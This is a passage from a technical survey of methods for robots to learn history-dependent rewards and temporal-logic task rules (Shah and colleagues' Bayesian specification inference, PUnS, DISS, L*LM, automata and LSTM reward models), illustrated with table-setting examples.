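If the total so far is +1, the plain dessert brings it to 2, which the logistic curve converts to an 88 percent chance of approval. The risky dessert brings it to either 5 or −3, with a 99 or 5 percent chance of approval, which averages 52 percent. If the total so far is −3, the plain dessert brings it only to −2, where approval is unlikely, so the robot gives up little by choosing the risky one.

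A robot that maximises the total score would always serve the dessert plain, because that gains 1 on average and the alternative gains 0. If half the dinners reach dessert at −3 and half at +1, this robot would win approval 50 percent of the time. A robot that remembers the total and chooses accordingly would win approval 62 percent of the time. We may not want this behaviour, though. The chance of approval is not much lower at a final total of −7 than at −2, so the robot gambles even if −7 means that the curtains catch fire.

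We can't remove the need for memory by choosing different step scores. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5. The chance of approval ranks trajectories in the same way as the return it is calculated from, but the logistic curve isn't a straight line, so the chance of approval can't be the return of a Markovian reward. There are exceptions if we only count the trajectories that are possible in one environment. For example, if only one path leads to each state, we can work out the history from the state. But a reward built for that environment may not produce the same behaviour in another.

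Chatterji and colleagues' efficient algorithm adds the running total to the state and rounds it to a grid. It also tracks two other totals, which are bonuses for exploring. For an attempt of 10 steps with totals of at most 5, their proof needs 60,000 grid intervals per total to get within 0.1 of the best plan, so the three totals have about 200 trillion combinations. That number grows only polynomially with the length of the attempt, but it is far too large to use. A task can need much less than this. For the dessert, one bit is enough, because the better choice changes only once, at a total of about −1.1.

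### Labels reveal a dependency only through contrast

To learn a dependency from labels, the robot needs some attempts that satisfy it and are approved, and others that break it and are rejected. If the robot always puts the fork first at both places, the teacher always approves. The rules "the same order at both places" and "any order" both predict this approval, so more of these attempts would not help the robot tell the two rules apart.

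The labelled attempts must also be varied enough to show that memory is necessary. Suppose the teacher approves fork–fork and knife–knife (the piece that goes first at each place) and rejects fork–knife. Let a and b be the rewards for starting with the fork and the knife at the first place, and c and d the same rewards at the second. A step reward can still fit all three labels, for example with a = 0, b = 2, c = 1, d = −1 and approval for any return above zero. The remaining attempt, knife–fork, then has a return of 3, the highest of the four. Because b + c always equals (a + c) + (b + d) − (a + d), any step reward that fits the first three labels scores knife–fork above both approved attempts. A robot that maximises such a reward will therefore choose knife–fork, which the teacher would reject.

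That rejection provides the missing contrast, but a learner can use it only if its model has memory. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a Markovian reward. Suppose we give the logistic label model a separate score for each of the two places and fit it to equal numbers of all four labels. It then predicts 50 percent approval for every attempt. More labels would not improve its predictions, and the teacher would appear to be answering at random.

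The robot's attempts have to vary in a different way for each kind of dependency. For a deadline, it has to do the same things at different speeds. If all its attempts take 20 to 25 seconds, the labels contain no information about a limit of 60. If the deadline could be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, six reliable labels are enough to find it, provided the robot can choose its timing and halve the range with each attempt. For a count, the robot has to knock one time too many or one too few. For the gripper, two attempts should differ only in the washing, and the recordings have to include it. If they don't, the learner has two identical recordings with opposite labels and can only treat one of them as an error.

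Demonstrations that all respect the rule can't supply this contrast, because they all have the same label. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys methods that learn rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. It points out that the rule "anything is acceptable" fits every set of positive examples. Methods that learn from such examples therefore need another reason to choose a stricter rule. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) favours rules that are short and that accept as little as possible beyond the examples.

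In one version of this approach, someone sets a maximum rule length. Among the rules within that limit that fit every example, the learner looks for one with no stricter alternative. If every demonstration goes plate, bowl, fork and the limit is generous, the learner will choose a rule that allows only that order. With a tighter limit, it may have to choose a looser rule, so whether the fork has to go last can depend on the limit even when the teacher's demonstrations are the same.

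Recorded failures can provide the missing rejections, but only if some of them break the rule in question and would otherwise have been acceptable.

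## Inferring temporal rules from demonstrations and acceptability judgements

Shah and colleagues get the missing rejections by having the teacher judge the robot's own attempts. The teacher first gives a couple of demonstrations, and the robot infers which rules could explain them. The robot then makes an attempt that some of these rules allow and others forbid, and the teacher says whether it was acceptable. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to combine demonstrations with acceptability judgements for tasks whose reward depends on history.

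### Rules as formulas

The candidate rules are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. These formulas are built from propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment. In the table-setting task, "Plate" could stand for "the plate is in its correct place". The method needs only a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false | ¬Fork: the fork is not in place |
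| p ∧ q | p and q are both true | Plate ∧ Bowl: both are in place |
| p → q | if p is true, so is q | Soup → Bowl: if there is soup, the bowl is in place |
| **F** p | p is true at some point | **F** Bowl: the bowl goes down eventually |
| **G** p | p is true throughout | **G** ¬Fork: the fork never goes down |
| p **U** q | q becomes true, and p is true until then | ¬Bowl **U** Plate: no bowl until the plate is down |

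The three rules for the table then look like this:

- **Rule A:** **F** Plate ∧ **F** Bowl ∧ **F** Fork
- **Rule B:** rule A ∧ (¬Bowl **U** Plate)
- **Rule C:** rule B ∧ (¬Fork **U** Plate) ∧ (¬Fork **U** Bowl)

Each part joined by ∧ is a clause, so A has three clauses, B has four and C has six. One of C's clauses is redundant, because a fork that comes after the bowl must also come after the plate. The method includes it anyway because it lists every pair in a required sequence.

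### The template and the prior

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so the robot considers only those that fit a template:

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_{g} \mathbf{G}\,g \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{w} (\pi_w \to \mathbf{F}\,\omega_w) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{(v,w)} \big(\pi_v \to (\neg\omega_w\,\mathbf{U}\,\omega_v)\big)$$

The first part contains conditions g that must hold throughout, such as keeping clear of a centrepiece. The second lists the subtasks to complete, where ω_w means that subtask w is complete and π_w means that it is needed this time. For example, whether the table needs a bowl may depend on the menu. The last part lists the pairs of subtasks in which v must be complete before w. Someone supplies all the possible conditions and subtasks in advance, and the robot works out which clauses belong in the rule.

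*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* defines the prior with a short random program that includes each possible "throughout" or "eventually" clause with 80 percent probability. To choose the orderings, the program shuffles the subtasks into a line and cuts the line after each one with 30 percent probability. Only subtasks in the same piece have to follow the order of the line. If we know that the rule is A, B or C, this prior gives them probabilities of 37, 29 and 34 percent, so the equal priors in the earlier examples were close to it.

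The choice of prior also limits what the robot can learn. One version always keeps the subtasks in a single line, so it gives A and B a probability of zero. Another allows branches, where one subtask must come before several others that can be done in any order. In a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, the branching version found more of the correct orderings when there were few demonstrations. After 30 demonstrations, however, it had not recovered the full rule, whereas the version that can cut the line into separate pieces had.

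### How the evidence changes the posterior

To apply the size principle exactly, we would have to count the trajectories that each rule accepts, which depends on the environment. Shah and colleagues count clauses instead. If a rule has N clauses and each could equally well be true or false, there are 2^N possible outcomes, and only one of them satisfies the whole rule. The likelihood of a trajectory τ with label L is therefore

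$$P(\tau, L \mid \varphi) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} 2^N & \text{if } L=1 \text{ and } \varphi \text{ accepts } \tau \\[2pt] \dfrac{2^N}{2^N-1} & \text{if } L=0 \text{ and } \varphi \text{ rejects } \tau \\[6pt] \varepsilon & \text{if } \varphi \text{ and the label disagree} \end{cases}$$

where ε is a very small number. A demonstration always has L = 1.

After one demonstration of plate, bowl, fork, the likelihoods of A, B and C are in the ratio 8 : 16 : 64. With equal priors, the posteriors are 9, 18 and 73 percent, close to the 11, 22 and 67 percent from counting the acceptable orders. They differ because C's three orderings are not independent. A random order satisfies all three with probability one in six, but the formula gives one in eight. The error grows with the length of the sequence. A fixed order for eight objects has 28 ordering clauses, and the formula gives a random order a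 one in 268 million chance of satisfying them all, when the true chance is one in 40,320.

Counting clauses also makes the result depend on how we write the rule. The clause ¬Bowl **U** Plate already requires the plate to be put down, so removing **F** Plate from rule B would not change which attempts the rule accepts, but it would halve the likelihood of every approved attempt.

Even so, counting clauses seems better than ignoring how narrow a rule is. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference* also tested a version that gives the same likelihood to every rule that fits a demonstration. On the task with four places, this version tended to infer simple formulas that captured little of the task, and clause counting recovered more of the true rule.

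The table follows the robot through one demonstration and two attempts of its own.

| Evidence so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of plate–bowl–fork | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Robot tries fork–plate–bowl: yes | 20% | 80% | about 0% |
| Robot tries bowl–plate–fork: no | about 0% | about 100% | about 0% |

The second row shows a flaw in the formula, which counts an approved attempt as another demonstration. The teacher would approve fork, plate, bowl under either A or B, so that answer should leave B at 67 percent, but the method raises it to 80 percent. In practice, the robot limits this error by avoiding attempts it already expects the teacher to approve.

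A real task has too many candidate formulas to check them all. With eight pieces of tableware and one centrepiece to avoid, the template and the cut-line prior allow about 200 million. The robot therefore samples formulas with the kind of random steps that Cui and Niekum used for rewards, and the share of samples at each formula estimates its posterior probability. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference* drew 10,000 samples, which took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

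The sampling may sometimes miss the best rule. In 67 of 71 human demonstrations of the eight-piece task, the fork went down before the spoon, and with the branching prior the most probable rule found made this a requirement. The extra clause multiplies the rule's likelihood by 2 for each of the 67 demonstrations that fit it, but with that study's value of ε, each of the four exceptions divides the likelihood by at least 2^148. The true rule should therefore have been far more probable, so the sampler had probably not found it.

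### Acting while the rule is uncertain

The robot may have to lay the table before it knows the rule. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* proposes four ways to score an attempt when there are several candidate rules. In its main example, as Shah and colleagues apply it to tableware, there are two:

- **Strict rule (probability 0.3):** never place the fork, place the bowl eventually, and don't place the bowl until the plate is down.
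- **Loose rule (probability 0.7):** never place the fork, and place the bowl eventually.

An attempt earns 1 for each rule it satisfies and −1 for each rule it breaks. The four criteria combine these scores differently.

| Criterion | What counts | Plate, then bowl | Bowl without plate | Fork placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Only the most probable rule | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | All rules equally | 2 | 0 | −2 |
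| Minimum regret | All rules, weighted by probability | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance-constrained, with a 30% risk limit | The most probable rules that together reach 70%, weighted by probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Any attempt that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the loose one, so the robot puts the plate down first under minimum regret and maximum coverage, although the plate is probably unnecessary. The strict rule has no effect under the other two criteria here.

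Minimum regret and maximum coverage differ when rules conflict. In another example, two compatible rules have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and a third rule that conflicts with both has probability 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable rules because there are more of them, while minimum regret satisfies the third. *PUnS* recommends minimum regret for rules learned from demonstrations and maximum coverage for rules from different experts.

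To plan, the robot keeps track of its progress on each rule by rewriting the formula after every step, so that only the remaining requirements are left. Once the plate is down, the strict rule turns into the loose rule. Once the bowl is down too, only "never place the fork" remains. Placing the fork makes either formula false. The strict rule can take four forms during an attempt and the loose rule three, which would give 12 combinations, but only five can occur:

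1. Nothing is down yet.
2. The plate is down, so both rules now require the same things.
3. The plate and then the bowl are down, and both rules are satisfied.
4. The bowl went down first, so only the loose rule is satisfied.
5. The fork is down, and both rules are broken.

The last three end the attempt, with rewards of 1, 0.4 and −1 under minimum regret. The method treats a rule as satisfied when only prohibitions are left, which is correct as long as the robot then stops. Adding this record of progress to the visible state gives an ordinary decision process with a Markovian reward. There are fewer combinations when rules overlap, as these two do. Because the record changes predictably, the robot can use each physical step to update its estimates for every stage of progress at once, which made learning faster.

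*PUnS* tested the criteria on setting the eight-piece table, using a posterior from 30 human demonstrations. The posterior contained 25 rules, and the true one was the fourth most probable. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, which leaves 6,720 acceptable orders for the eight pieces. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated attempts per criterion.

| Criterion | Rules used | States needed to track them | Different orders used | Attempts that broke the true rule |
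|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance-constrained, 10% risk limit | 4 | 449 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance-constrained, 30% risk limit | 3 | 353 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The most probable rule lacked one of the true orderings, so a robot that followed it alone failed half the time. On a physical robot arm, following this rule led to failure in 8 of 20 attempts, while the other criteria had no failures in 20 attempts each. Adding two more rules almost eliminated the errors, even though the true rule was not among the three. Using all 25 rules reduced the errors a little further, but the robot used fewer than a third of the acceptable orders. This caution is reasonable when nobody is available to answer questions.

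### Choosing what to show the teacher

When a teacher is available, the robot performs the attempt whose acceptability is most uncertain, which is called *uncertainty sampling*. It predicts the chance of a yes by adding the probabilities of the rules that accept the attempt. Under minimum regret, this chance is (1 + R)/2, where R is the reward at the end of the attempt, so the robot picks the attempt with R closest to zero.

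Given the strict and loose rules, the predicted chance of approval is 100 percent for placing the plate then the bowl, 70 percent for placing the bowl without the plate, and 0 percent for any attempt that places the fork. The robot therefore places only the bowl, since a yes would support the loose rule and a no the strict one. To carry out the attempt, it temporarily replaces its reward with one that gives 1 for reaching the chosen end state and −1 for straying from the paths that lead there.

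The same calculation explains the robot's choices in the table-setting example. After the demonstration of plate, bowl, fork, the predicted chance of approval is 27 percent for fork, plate, bowl and 9 percent for bowl, plate, fork. The robot tries fork, plate, bowl first because the verdict on it is less certain. If the teacher's verdicts are reliable, the most uncertain attempt also provides the most information about the rule. However, the robot plans only one attempt ahead, and the best single attempt is not always the best start to a series.

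In a later doctoral thesis, Shah (2021) also let the robot choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a verdict, depending on which would help more. This let the robot converge on the true rule even when the teacher did not choose demonstrations with teaching in mind.

### The simulation

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated world with up to five places to visit and up to five threats to avoid. They drew a true rule at random from the prior for each run and compared three kinds of training:

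- **Active:** two demonstrations, then verdicts on attempts that the robot chose by uncertainty sampling.
- **Random:** the same two demonstrations, then verdicts on attempts made up of random actions.
- **Batch:** demonstrations only.

All three received the same total number of trajectories. The number of verdicts ranged from one to six, with 200 runs for each number.

The measure of success was the number of clauses a candidate rule shares with the true rule, divided by the number of clauses in either. A posterior's score is the average over its rules, weighted by probability. Wrong rules can still score fairly well on this measure. If B is the true rule, A scores 0.75 and C scores 0.67. After the single demonstration in the table-setting example, the posterior already scores 0.73, although B has a probability of only 18 percent.

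Active training produced the highest similarity, and its lead grew with the number of trajectories. Shah reports in *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices* that active training identified the true rule with near certainty after eight trajectories, while doing as well with demonstrations alone was difficult even with 50.

The posterior was just as concentrated after batch training as after active training, but it was less similar to the true rule. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations caused this misplaced confidence, as in the table-setting example. Random attempts reduced the uncertainty more slowly. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2020) also reports preliminary tests of questions that changed only the most probable rule. These left the robot less certain than uncertainty sampling did, which suggests that the choice of question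 should take the whole posterior into account.

The simulation favours the method in some ways. The true rules came from the same prior that the robot used, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. The method's advantage over demonstrations may be smaller with human teachers, who may also give better demonstrations. Shah later found that people were better than a simulated teacher at training a robot through demonstrations alone, and that the best kind of training depended on the true rule.

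### Teaching a robot to lay a table

Shah and colleagues then asked people to teach a robot arm to lay a table with a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. In the first task, the robot had to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate before the bowl, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

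Each participant gave two demonstrations, moving one object at a time. They then judged three attempts that the robot chose, giving each verdict only after the robot had finished. Afterwards, the robot laid the table three more times to show what it had learned. Fifteen people taught the first task in person. When the pandemic stopped in-person sessions, another 12 took part by video, six on each task, and gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely.

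The robot made no errors in any of the 81 final attempts. A robot that placed all five objects in random order would succeed at the first task only one time in six, so luck does not explain the result. But these attempts could only reveal rules that were too loose. A robot with an overly strict rule would also have passed, and the minimum-regret criterion biases the robot towards strict rules.

On the first task, the true rule had the highest posterior probability for 14 of 21 participants, and for another four the most probable rule differed from it by one clause. On the second task, the true rule was the most probable for two of six participants, and the most probable rule was one clause off for another two. The median similarity was 0.87 on the first task, 0.78 on the second and 0.83 overall. Five trajectories were therefore enough to get close to the rule for most participants, but often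 not enough to identify it exactly when some objects were optional.

The study had no group that gave only demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how much the verdicts improved the result. The evidence on that comes from the simulation.

### Learning from labelled failures

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference* extended the original demonstration-only method to recordings labelled acceptable or unacceptable, so it does not need a robot that chooses what to try. A rejection makes every rule that accepts the attempt very unlikely. It weights the remaining rules almost equally, by a factor of 8/7 for a rule with three clauses and 64/63 for a rule with six, which slightly favours simpler rules.

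The test used 24 simulated air-combat training missions, each involving up to 36 aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each mission had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target in a set time window, and losing no more than 25 percent of friendly aircraft. In place of the robot, a program learned from 18 missions at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six.

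It scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, where 1 is perfect. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and learn their own summary of it, scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. They ended up always predicting the more common verdict. A restrictive template helps a lot with so few missions, provided the true rule roughly fits it.

The formulas also showed where the method went wrong. For the objective about friendly losses, the most probable rule also required shooting down 75 percent of the enemy aircraft and releasing the friendly side's weapons. Neither is part of the objective, but both usually happened in missions that achieved it. The failed missions could not correct this mistake, because only a successful mission without those events would show that the extra clauses are unnecessary. Similarly, the robot needs approval for a different order to learn that the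 fork doesn't have to go last.

### What the template can express

The template covers some of the six kinds of dependency directly, but it covers others only if someone has already defined a proposition that captures the difficult part.

| Kind of dependency | Does the template cover it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | ¬Bowl **U** Plate |
| Condition that must hold throughout | Yes | **G** ¬TouchesLaptop |
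| Early events that leave no visible trace | Yes, if a proposition records the event when it happens | ¬TouchesFood **U** Washed |
| Clock time and deadlines | Only with a proposition for the exact limit | ¬SixtySecondsPassed **U** SoupServed |
| Counts and repetitions | Only with propositions for the exact counts | **F** KnockedTwice ∧ **G** ¬KnockedThreeTimes |
| Accumulated amounts | Only with propositions for the exact thresholds | **F** Poured200ml ∧ **G** ¬Poured210ml |

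The air-combat study relied on such propositions. Experts supplied separate ones for losses of 25, 50 and 75 percent, and the program only had to choose among them, so it could not have learned a limit of 40 percent. The same applies to anything else the propositions leave out. In the dinner-table study, the propositions recorded only which objects were in place, so a teacher who rejected an attempt because the robot was too slow would have appeared to be objecting to the order.

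The template also can't express alternatives, such as "a cup or a glass", or rules that must be satisfied repeatedly. For example, the clause ¬TouchesFood **U** Washed stays satisfied after the first wash, even if the gripper gets dirty again.

The two-place example, where the fork and knife can go down in either order as long as the order is the same at both places, shows how this can make learning fail. Suppose the teacher approves fork first at both places and knife first at both, and rejects the two mixed orders. Any clause that fixes the order at either place contradicts one of the approvals, and a rule made only of the remaining clauses also accepts the mixed orders. Every rule in the template therefore gets at least one of the four verdicts wrong. The failure comes from the template, since LTL itself can express the teacher's rule.

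More recent work drops the template and learns from labels alone. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. The learner picks the shortest formula and another from the list, then asks for a label on a trajectory that only one of them accepts, so either answer eliminates at least one formula.

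In tests on 36 target rules with a simulated teacher, the learner always found a correct rule if it continued until no rival rule remained. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could make up any sequence of events, and 12.5 when the sequences had to be possible in a particular environment. Both figures include up to ten initial labels on random trajectories. In a separate worked example, the learner also found the rule that a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. This rule applies afresh each time, so it falls outside Shah and colleagues' template.

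The learner risked stopping too early when it compared its current formula with only three rivals at a time, shortest first. It found a correct rule in just 40 of 80 runs in the environments. Across all the ways of ordering the rivals, 300 random trajectories exposed only 21 of 135 wrong rules, because the wrong rules differed from the true ones only in rare situations. This is another reason for the robot to choose its attempts deliberately.

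Roy and Huang also let the teacher give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 percent. But when the learner used incorrect hints to narrow its search, it found the right rule in only 54 to 74 percent of runs. The target rules had at most three propositions, and the method uses no demonstrations. In larger tasks, where random attempts almost never succeed, a demonstration would still be valuable as a first example of acceptable behaviour.

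### When a label or a recording is wrong

Shah and colleagues assume the teacher's verdicts are always correct. The small constant ε keeps a single mistake from ruling out the true rule, but a mistake still counts heavily against it. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference* sets ε so that one contradiction cancels out four demonstrations that fit. With three objects, this makes ε about 1 in 17 million.

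Suppose the teacher means B but wrongly rejects fork, plate, bowl. After the demonstration, the odds of C against B were 4 to 1, and the mistake raises them to 68 million to 1. A correct yes to plate, fork, bowl would raise B's probability back to 66 percent, but the robot may never ask. B would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 10,000 formulas, so the robot would treat the question as settled. If the robot assumed an error rate of 10 percent, as in the earlier joint posterior, B would remain plausible.

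Other methods allow for some wrong labels by looking for the shortest formula that misclassifies at most a set share of the trajectories. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with errors in the recording itself, such as a faulty sensor that misses the moment when the plate goes down. It assumes that the true trajectory differs from the recorded one in at most k places. A rule fits an approved recording if it accepts at least one trajectory within that distance, and a rejected recording if it rejects at least one.

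In ten small tests with corrupted recordings, the method recovered part of the temporal structure in nine but never the exact rule. In one set of tests, the true rule was that the air conditioning must come on one step after a room is hot and occupied. The method usually learned that the air conditioning may be on only when the room is occupied, which leaves out the temperature and reverses the implication. Standard methods did worse overall and often missed the temporal structure entirely.

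Allowing for recording errors also weakens correct evidence. When the teacher rejects an attempt recorded as bowl, plate, fork, this normally rules out A, which accepts any order. But if one entry in the recording could be wrong, the fork may never have reached its place at the end. A would reject that attempt too, so it would remain a candidate.

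## Learning the memory itself with automata and recurrent networks

Shah and colleagues' template can't express the two-place rule. Other methods have no fixed list of clauses and instead learn from the data what the robot has to remember. Some build a finite automaton, whose memory has a few values that a person can read. Others train a recurrent neural network, which stores the past as a short list of numbers.

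### A rule as an automaton

A *finite automaton* has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the start, and a table that gives the next memory state after each event. The automaton accepts an attempt that ends in one of its *accepting* memory states. Rule B, plate before bowl, needs only three memory states if the robot always places all three objects.

| Memory state | After the plate | After the bowl | After the fork | Accepting? |
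|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plate yet (start) | Plate down | Broken | No plate yet | No |
| Plate down | Plate down | Plate down | Plate down | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

With the order fork, plate, bowl, the automaton stays in "no plate yet" after the fork, then moves to "plate down" and remains there, so it accepts. If the bowl goes down before the plate, the automaton moves to "broken" and can't leave. If the robot could stop early, the automaton would also have to track which objects are down, which would require seven memory states. The two-place rule needs four states: nothing laid yet, every place so far laid fork first, every place so far laid knife first, and mixed.

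Approval labels fit this kind of model directly, because an approved attempt must end in an accepting state and a rejected one must not. Any finite set of labels is consistent with many automata, so learners usually look for the smallest. They express the search as yes-or-no variables and constraints and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying all the constraints.

### Turning demonstrations into guessed labels

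A demonstration gives less information about which attempts are unacceptable. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for attempts that the demonstrator could have made but didn't, and guesses which of them must be unacceptable for the demonstrator's choices to make sense.

The example for DISS is the robot that has to dry off before it recharges. It moves on an eight-by-eight grid, where it must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava, and wind sometimes pushes it off course. In one demonstration, the wind pushes it into water, and it then detours to a drying tile before heading for the charger. The rule "recharge and avoid lava" would not explain the detour, but it makes sense if going straight from the water to the charger is unacceptable. DISS therefore adds the direct route to its examples as a guessed rejection.

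To compare candidate rules, DISS gives each rule φ a score called its energy, and lower is better:

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\,h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\sum_i \ln P(\tau_i \mid \varphi)$$

The size is the length of the automaton's description. The second term, h, is the *surprise*, which is large when the demonstrations τ_i would be improbable under the rule. The constant θ sets how much the surprise counts. The search repeats five steps:

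1. Find small automata that fit the current list of examples, and pick one.
2. Calculate how a noisily rational agent would act under that rule, using the maximum-entropy model.
3. Find the points in the demonstrations where a change in the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise most.
4. Choose a likely route that branches off at such a point, reverse the verdict that the current rule gives it, and add it to the list.
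5. Keep the longer list if it lowers the energy, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape from dead ends.

DISS can make these reversals in either direction. If the demonstrator passed up a route that the current rule accepts, DISS may mark that route as rejected, which makes the demonstrator's choice look better. If the demonstrator took a risk that could end in failure under the current rule, DISS may mark some of the failing outcomes as accepted, which makes the risk look smaller.

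Like the Bayesian methods, DISS can mistake a habit for a requirement. Suppose the teacher shows plate, bowl, fork, and the current candidate is rule A, which accepts any order. Marking bowl, plate, fork as a rejection would be correct. Marking plate, fork, bowl as a rejection would also reduce the surprise, but it would be wrong and would push the search towards rule C, the exact order. The size term favours B over C at first, because C needs a bigger automaton. But the size penalty is counted only once, while each repeat of the demonstration adds 1.1 to the surprise under B and nothing under C, if the teacher never errs. With θ = 1 and a size difference of 5, C overtakes B at the fifth repeat.

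Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the grid in two ways, and it learned the drying rule in both. In the first test, it received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four kinds of coloured tile. The energy dropped sharply at about round 15, when the search found that no attempt recovers from touching lava. In the second, easier test, it received one unfinished demonstration but started with the rules about the lava and the charger, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Two simpler searches, one that listed automata from the smallest up and one that chose its branching points at random, did much worse over the same number of rounds.

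The best automata still differed from the true rule on what may follow a visit to one kind of tile. On this grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, the difference hardly affected what the agent would do, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about it. The method also needs a planner with a model of how every action changes the world.

### Adding answers from a language model

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model to DISS. The learner finds the two smallest automata that fit the examples so far and picks a sequence of tiles that only one of them accepts. It then asks the language model, which is given a description of the task, whether the sequence is acceptable. The model reasons in text before answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". A yes or no becomes another labelled example, and after an "unsure" the learner asks about something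 else. When the researchers asked the model to write out the whole automaton, the result had little to do with the task.

The tests used the same grid and two demonstrations, and the learner could ask up to 32 questions per round. Without questions, the method is plain DISS, and its search ended before it found an automaton as good as the true one. More questions generally gave better automata, and many runs found exactly the right one. The demonstrations still mattered, because even when the description contained every rule, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of guesses from them to find a good automaton.

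Allowing "unsure" also helped, because the model otherwise made up answers about things the description did not cover. The benefit was largest when the learner used L\*, a classic algorithm that queries individual transitions, including many that make little difference to the task. In a sample exchange, the model justified each answer by checking only one of the three rules. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the error rate would probably be lower with a newer one.

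A person's approval labels could go into the same list as the guesses and the model's answers. *L\*LM* accepts examples whose labels are known in advance and guarantees that the final automaton agrees with them. A single yes to plate, fork, bowl would therefore rule out C permanently, however often the teacher repeated the favourite order. Neither study tested this with human labels.

### Where the events come from

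DISS and *L\*LM* need someone to define the events, such as "entered water". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) removes this requirement by having the SAT solver jointly find the automaton's transitions and a map from raw states to events. Pairs of trajectories supply the constraints.

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) find the events by clustering. They assume that situations which recur across demonstrations, such as a red block in its final position, are sub-goals. Each memory state represents the set of sub-goals completed so far, and the transition probabilities reflect how often people chose each order. The method used nine demonstrations to build an automaton for stacking two pairs of blocks.

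It is fast because what it remembers is fixed in advance, but this limits the rules it can represent. On the two-place task, placing the fork and knife at the first place leads to the same memory state in either order. An automaton built from one fork-first and one knife-first demonstration would therefore also accept fork first at one place and knife first at the other. Each sub-goal can occur only once, so the automaton can't represent a rule about repetition.

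### A trajectory as a bag of steps

Recurrent reward models don't need predefined events. Early and colleagues treat reward learning as *multiple-instance learning*, in which the learner gets labels for bags of items but not for individual items. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps and the label is the return. Standard multiple-instance methods often ignore the order of the items, so Early and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory network). It processes the steps in order and updates a hidden state at each step, using learned gates to control what to keep and replace.

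They compared three LSTM designs with a memoryless network. The table shows mean squared errors on the earlier key-and-treasure task, which they call Key.

| Design | How it scores a step | How it predicts the return | Error in return | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | From that step alone | Adds up the step scores | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | Change in predicted return since the previous step | From the final hidden state | 0.36 | 0.010 |
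| Instance-space LSTM | From the hidden state | Adds up the step scores | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Instance-space LSTM with a skip connection | From the hidden state and the current step | Adds up the step scores | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The embedding-space design predicts the return best here, but its step rewards are poor because it computes them only after training. On the Timer task, the error in these rewards was about 100, compared with 0.26 for the plain instance-space design. The design with a skip connection was the best on average. The connection gives the scoring network direct access to the current step, so the hidden state only has to store what matters from the past.

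Attention can replace the hidden state. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) uses a Transformer, which has direct access to all earlier steps, to split a final return into step rewards. The method can also correct the policy update by the difference between the true and predicted returns, so a poor split does not bias the update.

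### The five tasks

In the first four of Early and colleagues' tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the visible state contains only its position. The fifth is a modified version of a standard lunar landing simulation and lasts up to 500 steps.

| Task | What earns reward | What the model has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in the treasure zone, at −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 per step after that | The number of steps so far |
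| Moving | Being in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Where the zone is and which way it is moving |
| Key | Being in the treasure zone after collecting the key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, with a reward that grows with the time spent charging | The charge level |
| Lunar Lander | Staying on the pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | The number of steps on the pad |

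For each of the first four tasks, the models learned from 5,000 random trajectories that the researchers had selected to include a wide range of outcomes. Random behaviour almost never succeeds in Lunar Lander, so for that task they used 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward. A project that has to learn the reward from people would not have such agents. The researchers also set the size of the hidden state to two numbers because they knew that two were enough.

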